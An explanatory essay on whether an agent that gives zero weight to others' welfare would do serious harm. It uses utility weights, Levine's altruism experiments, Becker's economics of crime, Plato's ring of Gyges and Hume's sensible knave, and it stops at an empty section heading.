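# Would an agent that gives no weight to others' welfare be willing to do serious harm?

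## What a weight on others' welfare means, and the dispute over setting it to zero

Economists and decision theorists often describe what an agent wants with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The function can include other people's wellbeing, multiplied by a weight. The higher the weight, the more the agent would give up to spare others a loss. If the weight is zero, other people's gains and losses do not matter to the agent in themselves. Would such an agent kill, maim or enslave people whenever that served its goals?

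Commenters argued about this under Matthew Barnett's short-form posts on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. Barnett had been writing about how much social problems come from people's values and how much from their incentives. One commenter wanted to reserve the word "evil" for people who take an interest in making others worse off, and thought mere selfishness felt different. Another disagreed, arguing that someone who places exactly zero value on your wellbeing would kill you in a dark alley if they believed there was no chance of punishment, because you might have some money on you.

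The reply was that there are many psychopaths, and very few of them find that murdering people for spare change serves their goals, because people they may not care about are still more useful to them alive.

Both sides then made concessions. The dark-alley commenter allowed for exceptions: the killer might face punishment, the victim might fight back, or some other dealing with the victim might benefit the killer more. But if none of these applied, the commenter asked, what reason would a psychopath have not to murder a stranger who refused to deal with them at all? The other commenter answered that there is always some chance that one of these exceptions applies, and that this was most of the disagreement. As evidence, that commenter noted that strangers rarely murder each other, even though a fair number of people don't value others very highly. The same commenter had already admitted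 to being unsure what the disagreement was. It helps to first define the weight they were setting to zero.

### The weight as a number

For an agent and one other person, write

U = x + w · y

where x is the agent's own payoff, y is the other person's welfare, and w is the weight. Counting the agent's own payoff at 1 loses nothing. Hirota (2025), in *Rational Adversaries and the Maintenance of Fragility*, starts with a coefficient on each player's payoff and then works with the ratio of the two, since the ratio is all that affects a choice. One can read w as a price: the most that the agent would give up to get the other person one more unit.

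CORE Econ's *Social preferences* describes a game in which two farmers, Anil and Bala, each choose between a toxic pesticide, which damages the other's income, and a milder method of pest control. If both choose the milder method, each gets 3. If both use the pesticide, each gets 2. If only one uses it, he gets 4 and his neighbour gets 1. If Bala chooses the milder method and Anil gives Bala's payoff a weight of w, using the pesticide is worth 4 + w to Anil and the milder method is worth 3 + 3w.

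| Anil's weight on Bala | What Anil would pay | Value of spraying | Value of holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one unit to get Bala one unit | 5 | 6 |
| 0.1 | up to a tenth of a unit to get Bala one unit | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| 0 | nothing, either way | 4 | 3 |
| −0.5 | up to half a unit to make Bala lose one unit | 3.5 | 1.5 |

Anil stops spraying once the weight he gives Bala's welfare passes one half. Below that he sprays, whether he cares about Bala a little, doesn't care at all, or wants him ruined, so this choice alone doesn't show which of the three is true.

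The idea goes back to a footnote in Francis Ysidro Edgeworth's *Mathematical Psychics* (1881). Edgeworth considered two parties to a contract, X and Y, with utilities P and Π. Purely economic agents would each pursue their own utility. If they had some sympathy with each other's interests, as people already do at home, X would instead aim at P + λΠ, where λ is the "coefficient of effective sympathy". Y would have a coefficient too. As both coefficients rise, the range of bargains on which the two might settle shrinks towards the one with the greatest total utility. Edgeworth applied the coefficients only to people in a certain frame of mind, a qualification that later versions tend to drop. X pursues the weighted sum in a calm moment, and Y does not pursue one while rushing after self-gratification.

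### Units

Adding my payoff to your welfare makes sense only if we have specified how much of one equals how much of the other. Edgeworth took it as an axiom that pleasures can be measured and compared between people. His proposed unit was the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice, and it counted the same for everyone. That unit is hard to believe in, but we need some common unit because the size of a weight depends on how welfare is measured. If we record Bala's income in pence rather than pounds, Anil's weight of 0.5 becomes 0.005, even though he cares about Bala as much as before.

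Money is a poor substitute for welfare here, because a dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one. *A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications*, an essay that uses the same linear sum, gives an example in which welfare rises with the logarithm of wealth. If the donor is a hundred times richer than the recipient, a small gift raises the recipient's welfare by about a hundred times as much as it lowers the donor's. A donor who puts a weight of only 0.01 on the recipient's *welfare* is therefore just willing to give them a dollar, which amounts to a weight of 1 when measured in dollars.

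In an example from the CORE Econ textbook, the weight one person gives to another's pounds changes with how much money each has. Zoë, a student, has won £200 and can share it with her flatmate Yvonne. If they had £120 each, Zoë would give up only £4 to get Yvonne another £10, a weight of 0.4. At the split she chooses, £140 for herself and £60 for Yvonne, she would give up £1 to get Yvonne another £1, a weight of 1. This weight can change without Zoë caring any more about Yvonne's welfare. If welfare rose with the logarithm of money, a constant weight of 0.4 on Yvonne's welfare would lead Zoë to keep about £143 and give away about £57, close to the split in the example.

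Unlike other weights, a weight of zero stays the same whatever units we use to measure welfare. Changing the units multiplies the weight by a positive number, which never changes its sign. So we can call an agent indifferent or spiteful without settling how to measure welfare, but we can't call its positive weight "small" without doing so. The dark-alley comment concerns a weight of exactly zero, so it avoids this problem, which affects any claim about people who care about strangers "a little".

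### A modern version, with numbers from experiments

Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, used nearly the same sum. Levine gave each player's own money a weight of 1 and the money of others a coefficient between −1 and 1, which could differ from player to player. Players with a positive coefficient were altruistic, those with a coefficient of zero were selfish, and those with a negative coefficient were spiteful. Levine wanted to find the coefficients that would reproduce what people do in laboratory games.

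One of these was the ultimatum game, in which a proposer demands part of $10 and a responder either accepts and gets the rest, or rejects, in which case neither gets anything. A responder with a weight of zero should accept any demand short of the full $10. In the experiments Levine used, which were run in four countries, responders rejected about a third of demands of roughly $7 or more.

If a responder is indifferent between taking $3 while the proposer gets $7 and leaving both with nothing, the weight w he puts on the proposer's welfare must satisfy 3 + 7w = 0, so w is about −0.43. Such a person would pay up to 43 cents to cost a stranger a dollar. Proposers come from the same population as responders, and a proposer with this weight should demand $7, which on Levine's figures is worth 3.71 to him after allowing for the risk of rejection, compared with 3.43 for demanding $6. But about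 half of the proposers demanded around $6. If weights are fixed, the responders seem too spiteful to come from the same population as the proposers.

Levine let the weight depend on the opponent, so that a player puts a higher weight on someone who seems altruistic than on someone who seems spiteful. With that change the model fit the data, and Levine applied one set of values to other games, with 20% of people at a baseline coefficient of −0.9, 52% at −0.22 and 28% at 0.29. With these values, the formula gives a member of the middle group a weight of about −0.43 on an opponent believed to be spiteful and about −0.06 on one believed to be altruistic.

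These numbers are weak evidence about murder. Levine assumed three groups, and several other sets of values also fit the ultimatum data. Rejected offers are also poor grounds for concluding that nearly three quarters of people wish strangers ill. And Levine says that a formula linear in money would be unsuitable for large stakes. The form of the model is still useful here, particularly the finding that one fixed number per person was not enough to describe how people played even a $10 game.

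### Different weights for different people

Levine's players were anonymous, so it made sense to start them off with the same attitude towards every opponent. Outside the laboratory, people know whom they are dealing with, so the primer on caring gives every pair of people its own weight. In one example, a mother puts a weight of ½ on her partner and on each of her children, and one ten-thousandth on everyone else, which is just enough for her to give up her life to save ten thousand strangers. The primer leaves out negative weights, but the arithmetic works with them too. In a feud between neighbouring families, for example, each person could put a weight of ½ on their own family and −½ on the other.

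So "zero weight" primarily describes how an agent regards a particular person, as in the dark-alley comment, where *your* wellbeing counts for nothing with *me*. Many people who are devoted to their families might give someone else no weight. They can still have a reason to spare that person, because the death would grieve somebody they care about. An agent that gives zero weight to everybody lacks this indirect reason too, and the question of what zero weight implies is best asked about that agent.

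### Indifference, spite and selfishness

Indifference is a weight of exactly zero. Spite is a negative weight, meaning the agent wants the other's loss for its own sake. The difference is clearest when the agent gains nothing by harming someone. An indifferent agent then has no reason to do it and will refrain if it would lose anything at all, whereas a spiteful agent will accept some loss to do the harm. Hirota describes an extreme case, an adversary whose whole payoff is the shortfall in other people's total welfare, and points out that an agent with equal negative weights in Levine's model ranks outcomes the same way when its own payoff and the standard of comparison stay fixed. An adversary like this is hard to bargain with, because whatever is good for you is bad for it. One of the LessWrong commenters observed that selfishness leaves more room for cooperation.

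An indifferent agent can also act as if it cares about others. A factory owner with no feeling for her workers may still pay for a doctor, because sick workers produce less. The primer calls this instrumental caring and distinguishes it from terminal caring, which is concern for the other person's welfare as an end. Only terminal caring counts toward w. The point about psychopaths who find you more useful alive concerns instrumental caring, so it is consistent with a weight of zero.

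"Selfish" is a less suitable word for a zero weight, although Levine and many others use it. It causes no confusion in laboratory experiments where only cash is at stake, but in general x can stand for anything the agent wants apart from other people's welfare. A fanatic who is ready to die for a cause, or a collector who may go hungry to complete a set of stamps, could give zero weight to every other person's welfare without being selfish in the everyday sense. Conversely, most people we call selfish love their children, and so give some weight to their children's welfare.

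The dark-alley commenter also raised the case of Ayn Rand's heroes, who will not help others unless they profit by it but also refuse to profit by injuring others. The two-term sum cannot describe them, because with w at zero they have no reason to pass up a profitable injury. They must also be following a rule against harming, meaning a restraint on one's own acts that does not depend on how much the victim loses. The commenter thought that nobody who truly did not care about others would adopt such a rule, and that Rand's heroes must care more than they admit. That may be right as psychology, but a theory can add the rule without changing the weight. In *No-harm principle, rationality, and Pareto optimality in games* (Hargreaves Heap and Ismail, 2022), players maximise their own utility subject to a ban on harming anyone.

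### When an act counts as a harm

A ban on harming needs an account of what harm is. Hargreaves Heap and Ismail count a person as harmed when that person's payoff falls, which requires a reference point to measure the fall from. In a game with the same payoffs as the two farmers' game, an outcome of 2 each harms the players if they start from 3 each, but not if they start from 2 each. Hargreaves Heap and Ismail let any outcome of the game serve as the reference point and do not argue for one in particular.

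For killing, maiming and enslaving, it is enough to compare how the other person ends up with how they would have fared if the agent had left them alone from that moment on. A robber who kills his victim leaves him far below that baseline. A passer-by who ignores a drowning man leaves him at the baseline, so this is a failure to help, however disgraceful. If the passer-by pulls the man out and then puts him in chains, the chaining is a harm, since a man left alone on the bank could have walked home. Some cases are harder, such as that of a lifeguard who had promised to keep watch and lets a swimmer drown.

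The weight does not distinguish between doing harm and failing to help. Suppose an agent gains £1,000 by an act that kills a stranger, and on another day keeps £1,000 by declining to save one. If the strangers lose equally, the sum x + w · y is the same on both days. One of the LessWrong commenters thought failing to help was selfish too, but was not sure it compared with active harm. Barnett's examples of selfishness were failures to help, like keeping a spare room empty while others are homeless, whereas the alley is a case of harm. If people treat the two differently, as most would say they do, then something besides the weight affects their choices.

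### Three claims

The commenters' quarrel runs together three claims:

- An agent with zero weight has a conditional willingness to do serious harm: it would do the harm if that were safe and paid better than every other option.
- An agent with zero weight will often do serious harm in ordinary life.
- An agent with a positive weight will not do serious harm.

Read literally, the dark-alley comment is only about what the agent would be willing to do if there were no risk. The rarity of psychopaths murdering people for change is therefore no evidence against it, because psychopaths live among police, witnesses and victims who fight back. Replying that some risk is always present doesn't refute it either, since that leaves open what the agent would do if there were none. To settle the matter, one has to compare what the agent gains from the harm with what it risks and what else it could do,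 and ask whether it also follows a rule against harming.

The reply about psychopaths bears on how often indifferent agents do serious harm in practice, which is probably what most people want to know when they wonder whether to fear someone who does not care about them. That frequency cannot be worked out from the agent's utility function alone. It also depends on how likely the agent is to be caught, who would retaliate, and how much the agent benefits from the victim being alive and well.

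Whether raising the weight above zero changes what an agent does depends on the size of the weight, the size of the agent's gain, and how much the victim would lose, measured in the same units as the gain. Nobody in the exchange quite said that a positive weight rules out serious harm, though the word "exactly" in "exactly zero" does suggest that everything changes above zero. The commenter who brought up psychopaths thought the others were implying that a positive weight rules out serious harm, and rejected the idea because they held that circumstances matter more than an innate utility function.

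## When an agent with zero weight does harm

An agent that gives no weight to others' welfare still has to decide whether a harmful act would benefit it more than its other options. A standard economic model of this decision comes from Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which assumes that people commit an offence if they expect more utility from it than from using their time and other resources elsewhere. Becker's formula for the offender includes a gain, a chance of conviction and a punishment, but no separate term for the victim. He counts the harm to victims only when he calculates society's total loss from crime. To see how the weight an agent gives to others affects its choice, we have to add the victim's welfare to the agent's own calculation.

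### Deriving the rule

The agent's expected payoff from a harmful act is G − pS − R. G is what the agent gains before any losses, p is the probability that somebody punishes it, and S is how much it loses if punished. R is its expected loss from the victim's defence and from other people striking back or refusing to deal.

Now bring in the victim. If the agent leaves them alone, their welfare is y, and the harmful act lowers it by H. In the sum U = x + w · y, the harmful act is therefore worth

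G − pS − R + w(y − H)

The agent's best alternative gives it V. If that alternative leaves the victim's welfare at y, it is worth V + wy. The term wy stands on both sides and cancels, so the agent does the harm if

G − pS − R − wH > V

When the weight w is zero, the term wH drops out and the other terms stay the same. An indifferent agent may still spare someone because it fears prison, because the person is armed, or because it has something better to do, but not because of how much the person would lose.

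V includes only what the agent must give up to do the harm. If a robber can kill a man tonight and still go to work tomorrow, tomorrow's wages don't belong in V, because he earns them either way. Wages from a job the man was about to give him would count. The LessWrong commenters mentioned only better dealings with the victim, which is narrower than Becker's "other activities". If the killing would make the robber miss a train he wants to catch, V is above zero even if the victim refuses to deal with him.

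Often the best alternative changes the victim's welfare too. Suppose it is a trade from which the victim gains B. The alternative is then worth V + w(y + B), and the agent does the harm if

G − pS − R − V > w(H + B)

Parikh (2025), in *A Model for the Capability Approach*, gives an example that fits this version. Sona bought a car for $500 and offers it to Ravi for $600. It is worth $900 to him, so he would gain $300 from the sale and she would gain $100. Then Ravi gets a gun and makes her hand over the car for nothing, so he gains $900 and she loses $500. Here G is 900, V is 300, H is 500 and B is 100. If he has nothing to fear, Ravi prefers robbery as long as 600 > 600w, so he stops preferring it only when w reaches 1, where he values her dollars as much as his own. The threshold is this high because the robbery, compared with the sale, moves $600 from her to him and destroys nothing.

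Parikh's remedy is the law. An expected punishment worth more than 600 to Ravi makes buying the car the better choice again. If he gave Sona's payoff a weight of ½, a punishment worth more than 300 would be enough. At a weight of zero, both B and H drop out of his decision, and Ravi trades only when his own payoff is higher from trading.

B can also be negative. A robber might see only two ways to get past a guard, shooting him or breaking his arm. If the robber cares about the guard at all, he has a reason to break his arm rather than shoot him.

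### Fifty dollars in an alley

In the dark-alley case, suppose the victim has $50 (G) and punishment for murder would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000 (S). The victim can't fight back, nobody would retaliate, and the agent has nothing better to do, so R and V are both zero. An indifferent agent kills if 50 − 1,000,000p is above zero, which means the chance of punishment, p, is below 1 in 20,000.

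| Chance of punishment | Expected sanction | What the killing is worth to an indifferent agent |
|---|---|---|
| none | $0 | $50 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 | $40 |
| 1 in 20,000 | $50 | $0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 | −$950 |
| 1 in 10 | $100,000 | −$99,950 |

The original comment mentioned only a *chance* that the victim had some money. If one victim in ten carries $50 and the rest carry nothing, G falls to $5, and any chance of punishment above 1 in 200,000 would deter the agent. A more profitable option would also deter the agent. If the agent could instead make $60 by selling the victim a fake watch, killing him for $50 would leave the agent worse off, even in a city without police.

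Now suppose the agent would inherit $5 million if the victim died. With S still at $1,000,000, even certain punishment leaves the agent $4 million ahead. If punishment were as bad as losing $20 million, the agent would refrain from killing only if the chance of punishment were above 1 in 4. Almost any danger outweighs a gain as small as spare change, so the fact that psychopaths rarely murder for it is poor evidence about whether they would murder for an inheritance.

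The p in the rule is the agent's own estimate of the chance when it decides. Wang and Pei (2019) model drunk driving in *The Optimal Deterrence of Crime*. They also subtract expected punishment from the gain, and they allow the chance people perceive to differ from the true one. People in their model can also differ in other traits, such as how much they discount the future. Two agents with zero weight can therefore behave differently under the same laws. One that puts the risk at 1 in 100,000 will kill for the $50 even if the true risk is 1 in 10.

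### How large a weight is enough

Solving the rule for w gives the threshold weight, the smallest weight at which the agent no longer prefers the harmful act:

w* = (G − pS − R − V) / H

Assume that the victim's loss of life is valued at $10 million, a figure that needs some explaining, and that the agent faces no costs and has no better option. The agent will then refuse to kill for $50 only if the weight it gives the victim's welfare is above a threshold of 0.000005. An agent with that weight barely cares about others, since it would give up $1 only to spare a stranger a loss of at least $200,000. For a gain of $5 million the threshold is 0.5, so the agent must be willing to give up $1 to spare a stranger a loss of $2.

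Giving others' welfare a tiny positive weight instead of zero stops an agent from killing for small gains but does little to stop it from killing for large ones. The mother in *A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications* gives strangers a weight of one ten-thousandth. If a life is valued at $10 million, a stranger's death is as bad for her as losing $1,000. If this calculation captures all her motives, she will not kill a stranger for $900, but she will for $5,000 if she can do it safely. She is not a monster by ordinary standards, since she would die to save enough strangers.

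The agent would give up at most wH to prevent the victim's loss. If inflicting the loss had no other downside for the agent, it would do so for any gain greater than wH. This threshold falls smoothly as the weight w falls. The only difference at zero is that no gain is too small for the agent to kill for, whereas at any positive weight some gains are.

When the agent expects to lose more than it gains from the act, the threshold w* is negative. In the alley with a 1 in 1,000 chance of punishment, w* is −950 divided by 10 million, or −0.000095. An agent with zero weight would not kill there, because only a spiteful agent with a weight below w* would.

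Weights estimated from laboratory games can't safely be carried over to decisions about serious harm. In Levine's model of the ultimatum game and similar experiments, about half of people put a weight of roughly −0.06 even on an opponent they believe to be altruistic. If the opponent's death counts as a $10 million loss, that weight makes it worth $600,000 to them, so they would kill the opponent despite a 1 in 10 chance of a million-dollar punishment. It plainly isn't true that half the population would do this, which supports Levine's caution about large stakes.

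An agent may also only risk doing harm, as Wang and Pei's drivers do. Suppose a drunk man saves $20 by driving home instead of taking a taxi, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone. (These figures are invented and leave out his own risk of injury or arrest.) The expected harm is $100, so his threshold weight is 0.2, which is 40,000 times the weight that rules out murder for $50. Someone who would be horrified to kill for a wallet may still give others' welfare far too little weight to take the taxi.

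### Why a dollar value for the victim's loss is only a device

If somebody wants $1,000 to accept an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, multiplying by 10,000 values their life at $10 million. Few people would sell their lives for that amount, and the same person might refuse any sum for certain death. Other methods give different values. Becker used official estimates of the cost of murder that counted the victims' lost earnings but not the value of life itself, so a pensioner's death would have cost almost nothing.

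Switching from dollars to utility does not remove the difficulty. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an essay on adding up different people's utilities, warns that twice as much utility is not twice as much goodness, because utility here is defined precisely, in terms of decisions. One loss is twice as large as another for me if I have no preference between suffering the smaller one for certain and tossing a coin between the larger one and nothing. This definition lets me compare my own losses with each other, but not my loss with your gain.

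The rule doesn't need a correct value for H, because H enters only as part of wH. One could measure wH directly, as the amount the agent would pay to prevent the death, without putting a price on the victim's life. In the alley calculation, the $10 million made no difference to the result because w was zero.

### Harming one person for the sake of others

When an act affects several people, the agent adds up all their gains and losses, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose a surgeon could kill one patient and use the organs to save five others, without ever facing any consequences. He gives all six the same weight w, and each death is a loss of H. Killing the one patient changes his total by 5wH − wH, or 4wH. Any positive weight therefore gives him a reason to kill, and the more he cares about his patients, the more effort he will make to do it. A surgeon who gives all six zero weight has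 no reason to kill, so the one patient is safer with him.

Unequal weights can have a similar effect. Suppose the mother in the primer could save her child only by having a stranger killed. If a life is valued at $10 million, the child's survival is worth $5 million to her and the stranger's death costs her $1,000. If she gave no weight to the child's welfare, she would have no reason to have the stranger killed.

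The primer also shows that when people care about each other unevenly, everyone affected can consent to a plan that lowers total welfare. For example, three relatives might each give a child's welfare a weight of ½ and give one another's no weight. A plan raises the child's welfare by 10 and lowers each relative's by 4. Each relative counts this as a gain of 1 (half of 10, minus 4), so all three agree, and so does the child, but total welfare falls by 2. The primer shows that this can happen only if at least two people personally lose. It can't happen if anyone affected is perfectly altruistic, because that person would agree only to a plan that raised the total.

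Even a perfectly altruistic agent, one that gives everyone a weight of 1, will harm one person whenever the gains to everybody else, itself included, are larger than the harm. With only two people involved, and no costs or better options, it does the harm if its gain G is greater than the victim's loss H. Becker makes the same comparison for society as a whole, counting the net damage from crime as the harm to victims minus the gain to offenders. Most people would say that the surgeon must not kill his patient even though the total gains exceed the harm, and the weighted sum doesn't account for that conviction.

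### Ties

If a harmful act and the best alternative benefit an indifferent agent equally, the agent has no reason to do the harm and no reason to avoid it. Suppose a factory owner has two equally cheap places to dump waste, one of them upstream of a village well. If she gives the villagers' welfare any positive weight, she uses the other place, and if she is spiteful, she uses the one upstream of the well. If she is indifferent, she could choose either.

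Exact ties between harming people and leaving them alone must be rare, because killing someone takes some effort, which usually gives an indifferent agent at least a slight reason not to do it. But if the indifferent owner can save a dollar by dumping poison upstream of the villagers' well, and no one will ever trace it, she dumps it there. The villagers' deaths are of no use to her, so G is just the dollar she saves.

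### Attitudes to risk

Subtracting pS from the gain assumes that the agent cares only about the average result. Becker's own formula is more general. If Y is the offender's income from the offence, including any satisfaction from it, f is the punishment converted into money, and U is the utility of income, then the expected utility of the offence is

pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

If every extra dollar adds the same utility, the agent is risk neutral, and this formula ranks acts in the same order as Y − pf. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the last, the agent is risk averse, and a small chance of a ruinous loss deters it more than a certain loss of the same expected amount.

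The chance of punishment needed to stop the killer in the alley depends on his attitude to risk. If he has $1.1 million, punishment would leave him with about $100,000. If he is risk neutral, a 1 in 20,000 chance of punishment is enough to stop him. If his utility rises with the logarithm of his wealth, he is risk averse, and a chance of about 1 in 53,000 is enough. If his utility rises with the square of his wealth, he likes risk, and it takes a chance of about 1 in 11,000.

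His attitude to risk also affects which threats deter him. A 1 in 20,000 chance of losing $1,000,000 and a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $500,000 both cost $50 on average. To the risk-averse killer, the first is as bad as losing about $132 for certain, and the second is as bad as losing about $67 for certain. Becker shows that, in general, a risk-averse offender responds more to a rise in the punishment than to an equal percentage rise in the chance of it, while an offender who likes risk responds more to the chance.

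None of this matters if the act is perfectly safe. If p and R are zero, the killer is certain to end up $50 richer, so anyone with a weight of zero who prefers more money to less will want to go ahead, however timid they are.

### The objection to hypothesizing zeros

The commenter who brought up psychopaths complained that one "can't hypothesize zeros" and get anywhere. This could mean that nobody gives another person's welfare exactly zero weight, or that nobody believes the risk is exactly zero, and both may well be true.

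The dark-alley argument works for any weight below 0.000005, not only for zero. That range is very narrow, though. Someone who would give up just $100 to save a stranger's life has a weight of 0.00001, which is already twice the threshold. If few people fall between zero and 0.000005, the objection is fair for murder over a small sum. It is much weaker for a murder that pays $5 million, where the threshold is 0.5. Anyone who would give up less than $5 million to save a stranger falls below that, which must include nearly everybody.

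The risk of punishment doesn't have to be zero either. It only has to be below 1 in 20,000 for the $50 or, if punishment is as bad as losing $20 million, below 1 in 4 for the $5 million. Whether agents ever face such odds, and believe they do, depends on police, witnesses and victims.

Besides, a conditional can be true even if its condition rarely or never holds. A wine glass would break if someone dropped it, even if no one ever does. Cicero gave this kind of reply in *De officiis*, where he retells Plato's story of Gyges, who used a ring that made him invisible to murder his king and take the throne. Some philosophers objected that such a thing was impossible. As Woolf (2013) explains in *Cicero and Gyges*, Cicero answered by asking what they would do if it *were* possible. If they said they would do whatever benefited them, they would be confessing to a criminal character, and if they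 said they wouldn't, they would be conceding that people should avoid shameful acts for their own sake.

Woolf is not fully satisfied with this. The philosopher Christopher Shields has defended impossible cases by arguing that they show readers something real about their own motives, but Woolf wonders why the discovery should trouble anyone if the case can't occur. T. H. Irwin has pointed out that we all sometimes get the chance to do wrong with impunity. Woolf answers that we are never certain of that impunity, and that certainty would remove an entire kind of constraint.

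In the alley, however, certainty of escaping punishment is worth only $10 to the indifferent agent, because killing is worth $50 with no chance of punishment and $40 with a 1 in 100,000 chance. Woolf's better point, about human nature, is that we have no firm idea what a person with such a ring would be like, or whether they would still be recognisably human. This is a good reason to distrust anyone's confident account of what *they* would do with the ring. An agent defined by a utility function is different, because the function already gives a value to the outcome in which nobody is caught.

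An agent with zero weight will do serious harm if the act is safe and benefits the agent more than every other option. This is close to a tautology, because when the act is safe and w is zero, the rule reduces to G > V, which states that same condition. The result holds only if the sum covers everything that guides the agent's choices, since an agent that also followed a rule against harming could refuse. Under the same rule, an agent with a positive weight will also do serious harm whenever the gain, minus costs and the value of the best alternative, exceeds wH. The algebra does not show how often indifferent agents do serious harm in ordinary life.

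## Punishment and the chance of being caught

Fear of being caught is the most obvious thing that might stop an agent that gives no weight to others' welfare. Philosophers have long asked how much ordinary decency depends on that fear, most famously by imagining people without it.

### The ring of Gyges

In Book II of *The Republic*, Plato has Glaucon, one of Socrates' companions, make the strongest case he can against justice. Glaucon says that, on the common view, it is best to wrong others and go unpunished, and worst to be wronged without being able to retaliate. People who can't get away with wronging others or avoid being wronged agree not to wrong one another, and they call the terms of this agreement justice. They put up with it because they are too weak to wrong others and go unpunished.

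Glaucon supports this with the story of Gyges and his ring of invisibility. He imagines two such rings, one worn by a just man and the other by an unjust man. Both men, he says, would take what they liked from the market, walk into any house, and kill or free from prison whomever they chose. If the just man behaves like the unjust one as soon as it is safe, only compulsion was keeping him just.

The ring reduces the chance of punishment, p, to about zero. It also removes most of the threat of retaliation, since a victim can hardly fight someone he can't see. An agent that gives no weight to others' welfare faces the same choice as in the dark alley, except that it could gain a throne instead of $50. Glaucon is right about that agent, but he makes his claim about everybody. He thinks that nobody cares enough about others, or holds firmly enough to a rule, to resist what the ring could bring.

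He has little evidence for this. He says that all men believe in their hearts that injustice benefits them more than justice, and that onlookers would think a man who never used the ring an idiot, though they would praise him to each other's faces for fear of suffering injustice themselves. At most, this is evidence of what people privately think of honesty. Even Gyges's crime wasn't perfectly safe, since the queen helped him kill the king and could have betrayed him.

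Glaucon does not hold the view himself and wants Socrates to refute it. His prediction about what people would do leaves open whether they would be better off for doing it, so he adds a second test. He compares a just man, whom everyone believes to be unjust and who is whipped, blinded and impaled for it, with an unjust man who has a perfect reputation, and asks which is happier. Glaucon's brother Adeimantus complains that parents and poets praise justice only for its rewards. He adds that the same poets say sacrifices can win over the gods, so a thief could buy forgiveness with what he stole. Adeimantus thinks that if people had learned from childhood that injustice is the greatest evil a soul can contain, they would keep themselves from doing wrong.

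According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Ethics and Politics in The Republic*, the brothers want Socrates to show that it is always better to be just, however other people and the gods respond. In his answer, which takes up most of the *Republic*, Socrates divides the soul into reason, spirit and appetite, and in Books VIII and IX he offers three "proofs" that the just life is better. In Book X he concludes that justice is the best thing for the soul itself, which ought to act justly with or without the ring. He waits until this point to ask Glaucon to give back the assumption that injustice can stay hidden. He had granted it for the sake of argument, and he thinks that the gods, at least, know who is just.

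Socrates' answer doesn't depend on caring about the victim. If killing the king damages Gyges' soul by more than the throne is worth to him, his gain G is negative, and he has reason not to do it even if the king's death means nothing to him. An agent that gives no weight to others' welfare would therefore be safe to be around if it believed Socrates and cared about its soul.

But an agent that prefers the throne to a well-ordered soul will still use the ring. Even if Socrates is right about what the soul ought to do, Glaucon could still be right about what people would do, which was the subject of his story.

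### The sensible knave

In the conclusion of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume describes a more ordinary offender, the "sensible knave". The knave accepts that honesty is usually the best policy and that no society could last without respect for property. But he also notices that a dishonest act will sometimes add a good deal to his fortune without doing society much damage, so he follows the general rule and takes advantage of the exceptions. Hume has cheating in mind, but the same reasoning would also apply to a well-hidden murder for an inheritance.

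Hume's knave has no magic ring, so he waits for occasions when he is unlikely to be caught. Hume admits that a man who thinks this reasoning needs an answer will be hard to satisfy. If such a man feels no reluctance at the thought of villainy, he has lost a considerable motive to virtue, and we should expect him to act accordingly. Hume says that honest people dislike treachery too much for any profit to outweigh it, and that they value their peace of mind.

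Hume then questions whether the knave's secrets are as safe as he supposes. Knaves intend to cheat in moderation, but sooner or later they give in to a tempting occasion, and nobody trusts them again. Hume grants them complete secrecy only in his last paragraph on the subject, and even then he says they have given up a character they could enjoy reflecting on in exchange for "worthless toys and gewgaws".

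*Hume's Ethics* (2023) calls it debatable whether Hume's answer is fully satisfactory. The answer amounts to conceding that someone who gives no weight to others' welfare and has no conscience would do harm if he expected to get away with it. The warning about temptation gives such a person a reason to be more careful, and the remark about character matters to him only if he wants to think well of himself.

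Hume doubted that anyone gives no weight at all to others' welfare. Earlier in the chapter he says that everybody has some benevolence, perhaps too weak to move a finger, but enough to make them prefer what is useful to mankind when everything else is equal. Here that would count as a positive weight very close to zero. It would settle ties but little else, and it would not stop a knave who stood to gain a fortune. So most of the restraint that Hume finds in honest people must come from their antipathy to treachery and their self-respect. The antipathy looks more like a rule against harming than a weight on others' welfare, since it is directed at the act itself.

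### Certainty and severity

In real life the chance of punishment is rarely zero, and governments can change it. Becker argues that some people become criminals because they stand to gain more or lose less from crime than others do, not because their basic motivation differs. If so, a city could reduce crime by catching more offenders or punishing them more harshly, without making anybody kinder.

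Which of the two works better depends on the offenders' attitude to risk, and Becker shows why in a footnote. Y is again the income from the crime, f the punishment in money and U the utility of income, and U′ is the extra utility from one more dollar. A 1% rise in the chance of punishment costs the offender utility in proportion to

p[U(Y) − U(Y − f)]

and a 1% rise in the punishment costs utility in proportion to

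p · f · U′(Y − f)

Dividing both by pf leaves the average value of the dollars the punishment takes and the value of the last dollar it takes. For a risk-averse offender, the last dollar is worth more than the average, so the offender responds more to severity than to certainty. The reverse is true for an offender who likes risk.

People with experience of the courts had long believed that the certainty of punishment deters crime more than its severity does. Becker inferred from this that offenders must, on balance, like risk. People who like risk will accept a lower average income in order to take it, so he concluded that, at the margin, criminals would earn less from crime than they could from safer legal work.

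We don't have to accept that conclusion, because certainty can matter more even to people who dislike risk. Wang and Pei use a model in which people discount a punishment according to how far off it is. If each year in prison is as bad as r, the discount rate is k, and a sentence of length τ starts after a delay t, the whole sentence feels as bad as

(r/k) · log[1 + kτ/(1 + kt)]

Suppose k is 0.5 per year, so a punishment two years away feels half as bad as one today. Ten years in prison starting today then feel as bad as about 3.6 undiscounted years, and twenty years feel as bad as about 4.8. Doubling the sentence adds only about a third to the deterrent, because the second decade is too far away to frighten this offender much, while doubling the chance of receiving the sentence doubles the deterrent.

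The criminologist Daniel Nagin offers another explanation in *Deterrence*. He points out that people who are arrested lose the good opinion of friends and family, and often their social and economic standing, whatever the court later decides. Suppose the arrest is as bad for someone as losing $600,000 and the sentence is as bad as losing $400,000. Doubling the sentence raises the expected loss by 40%, but doubling the chance of arrest doubles the expected loss, provided the sentence still follows.

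### What the studies found

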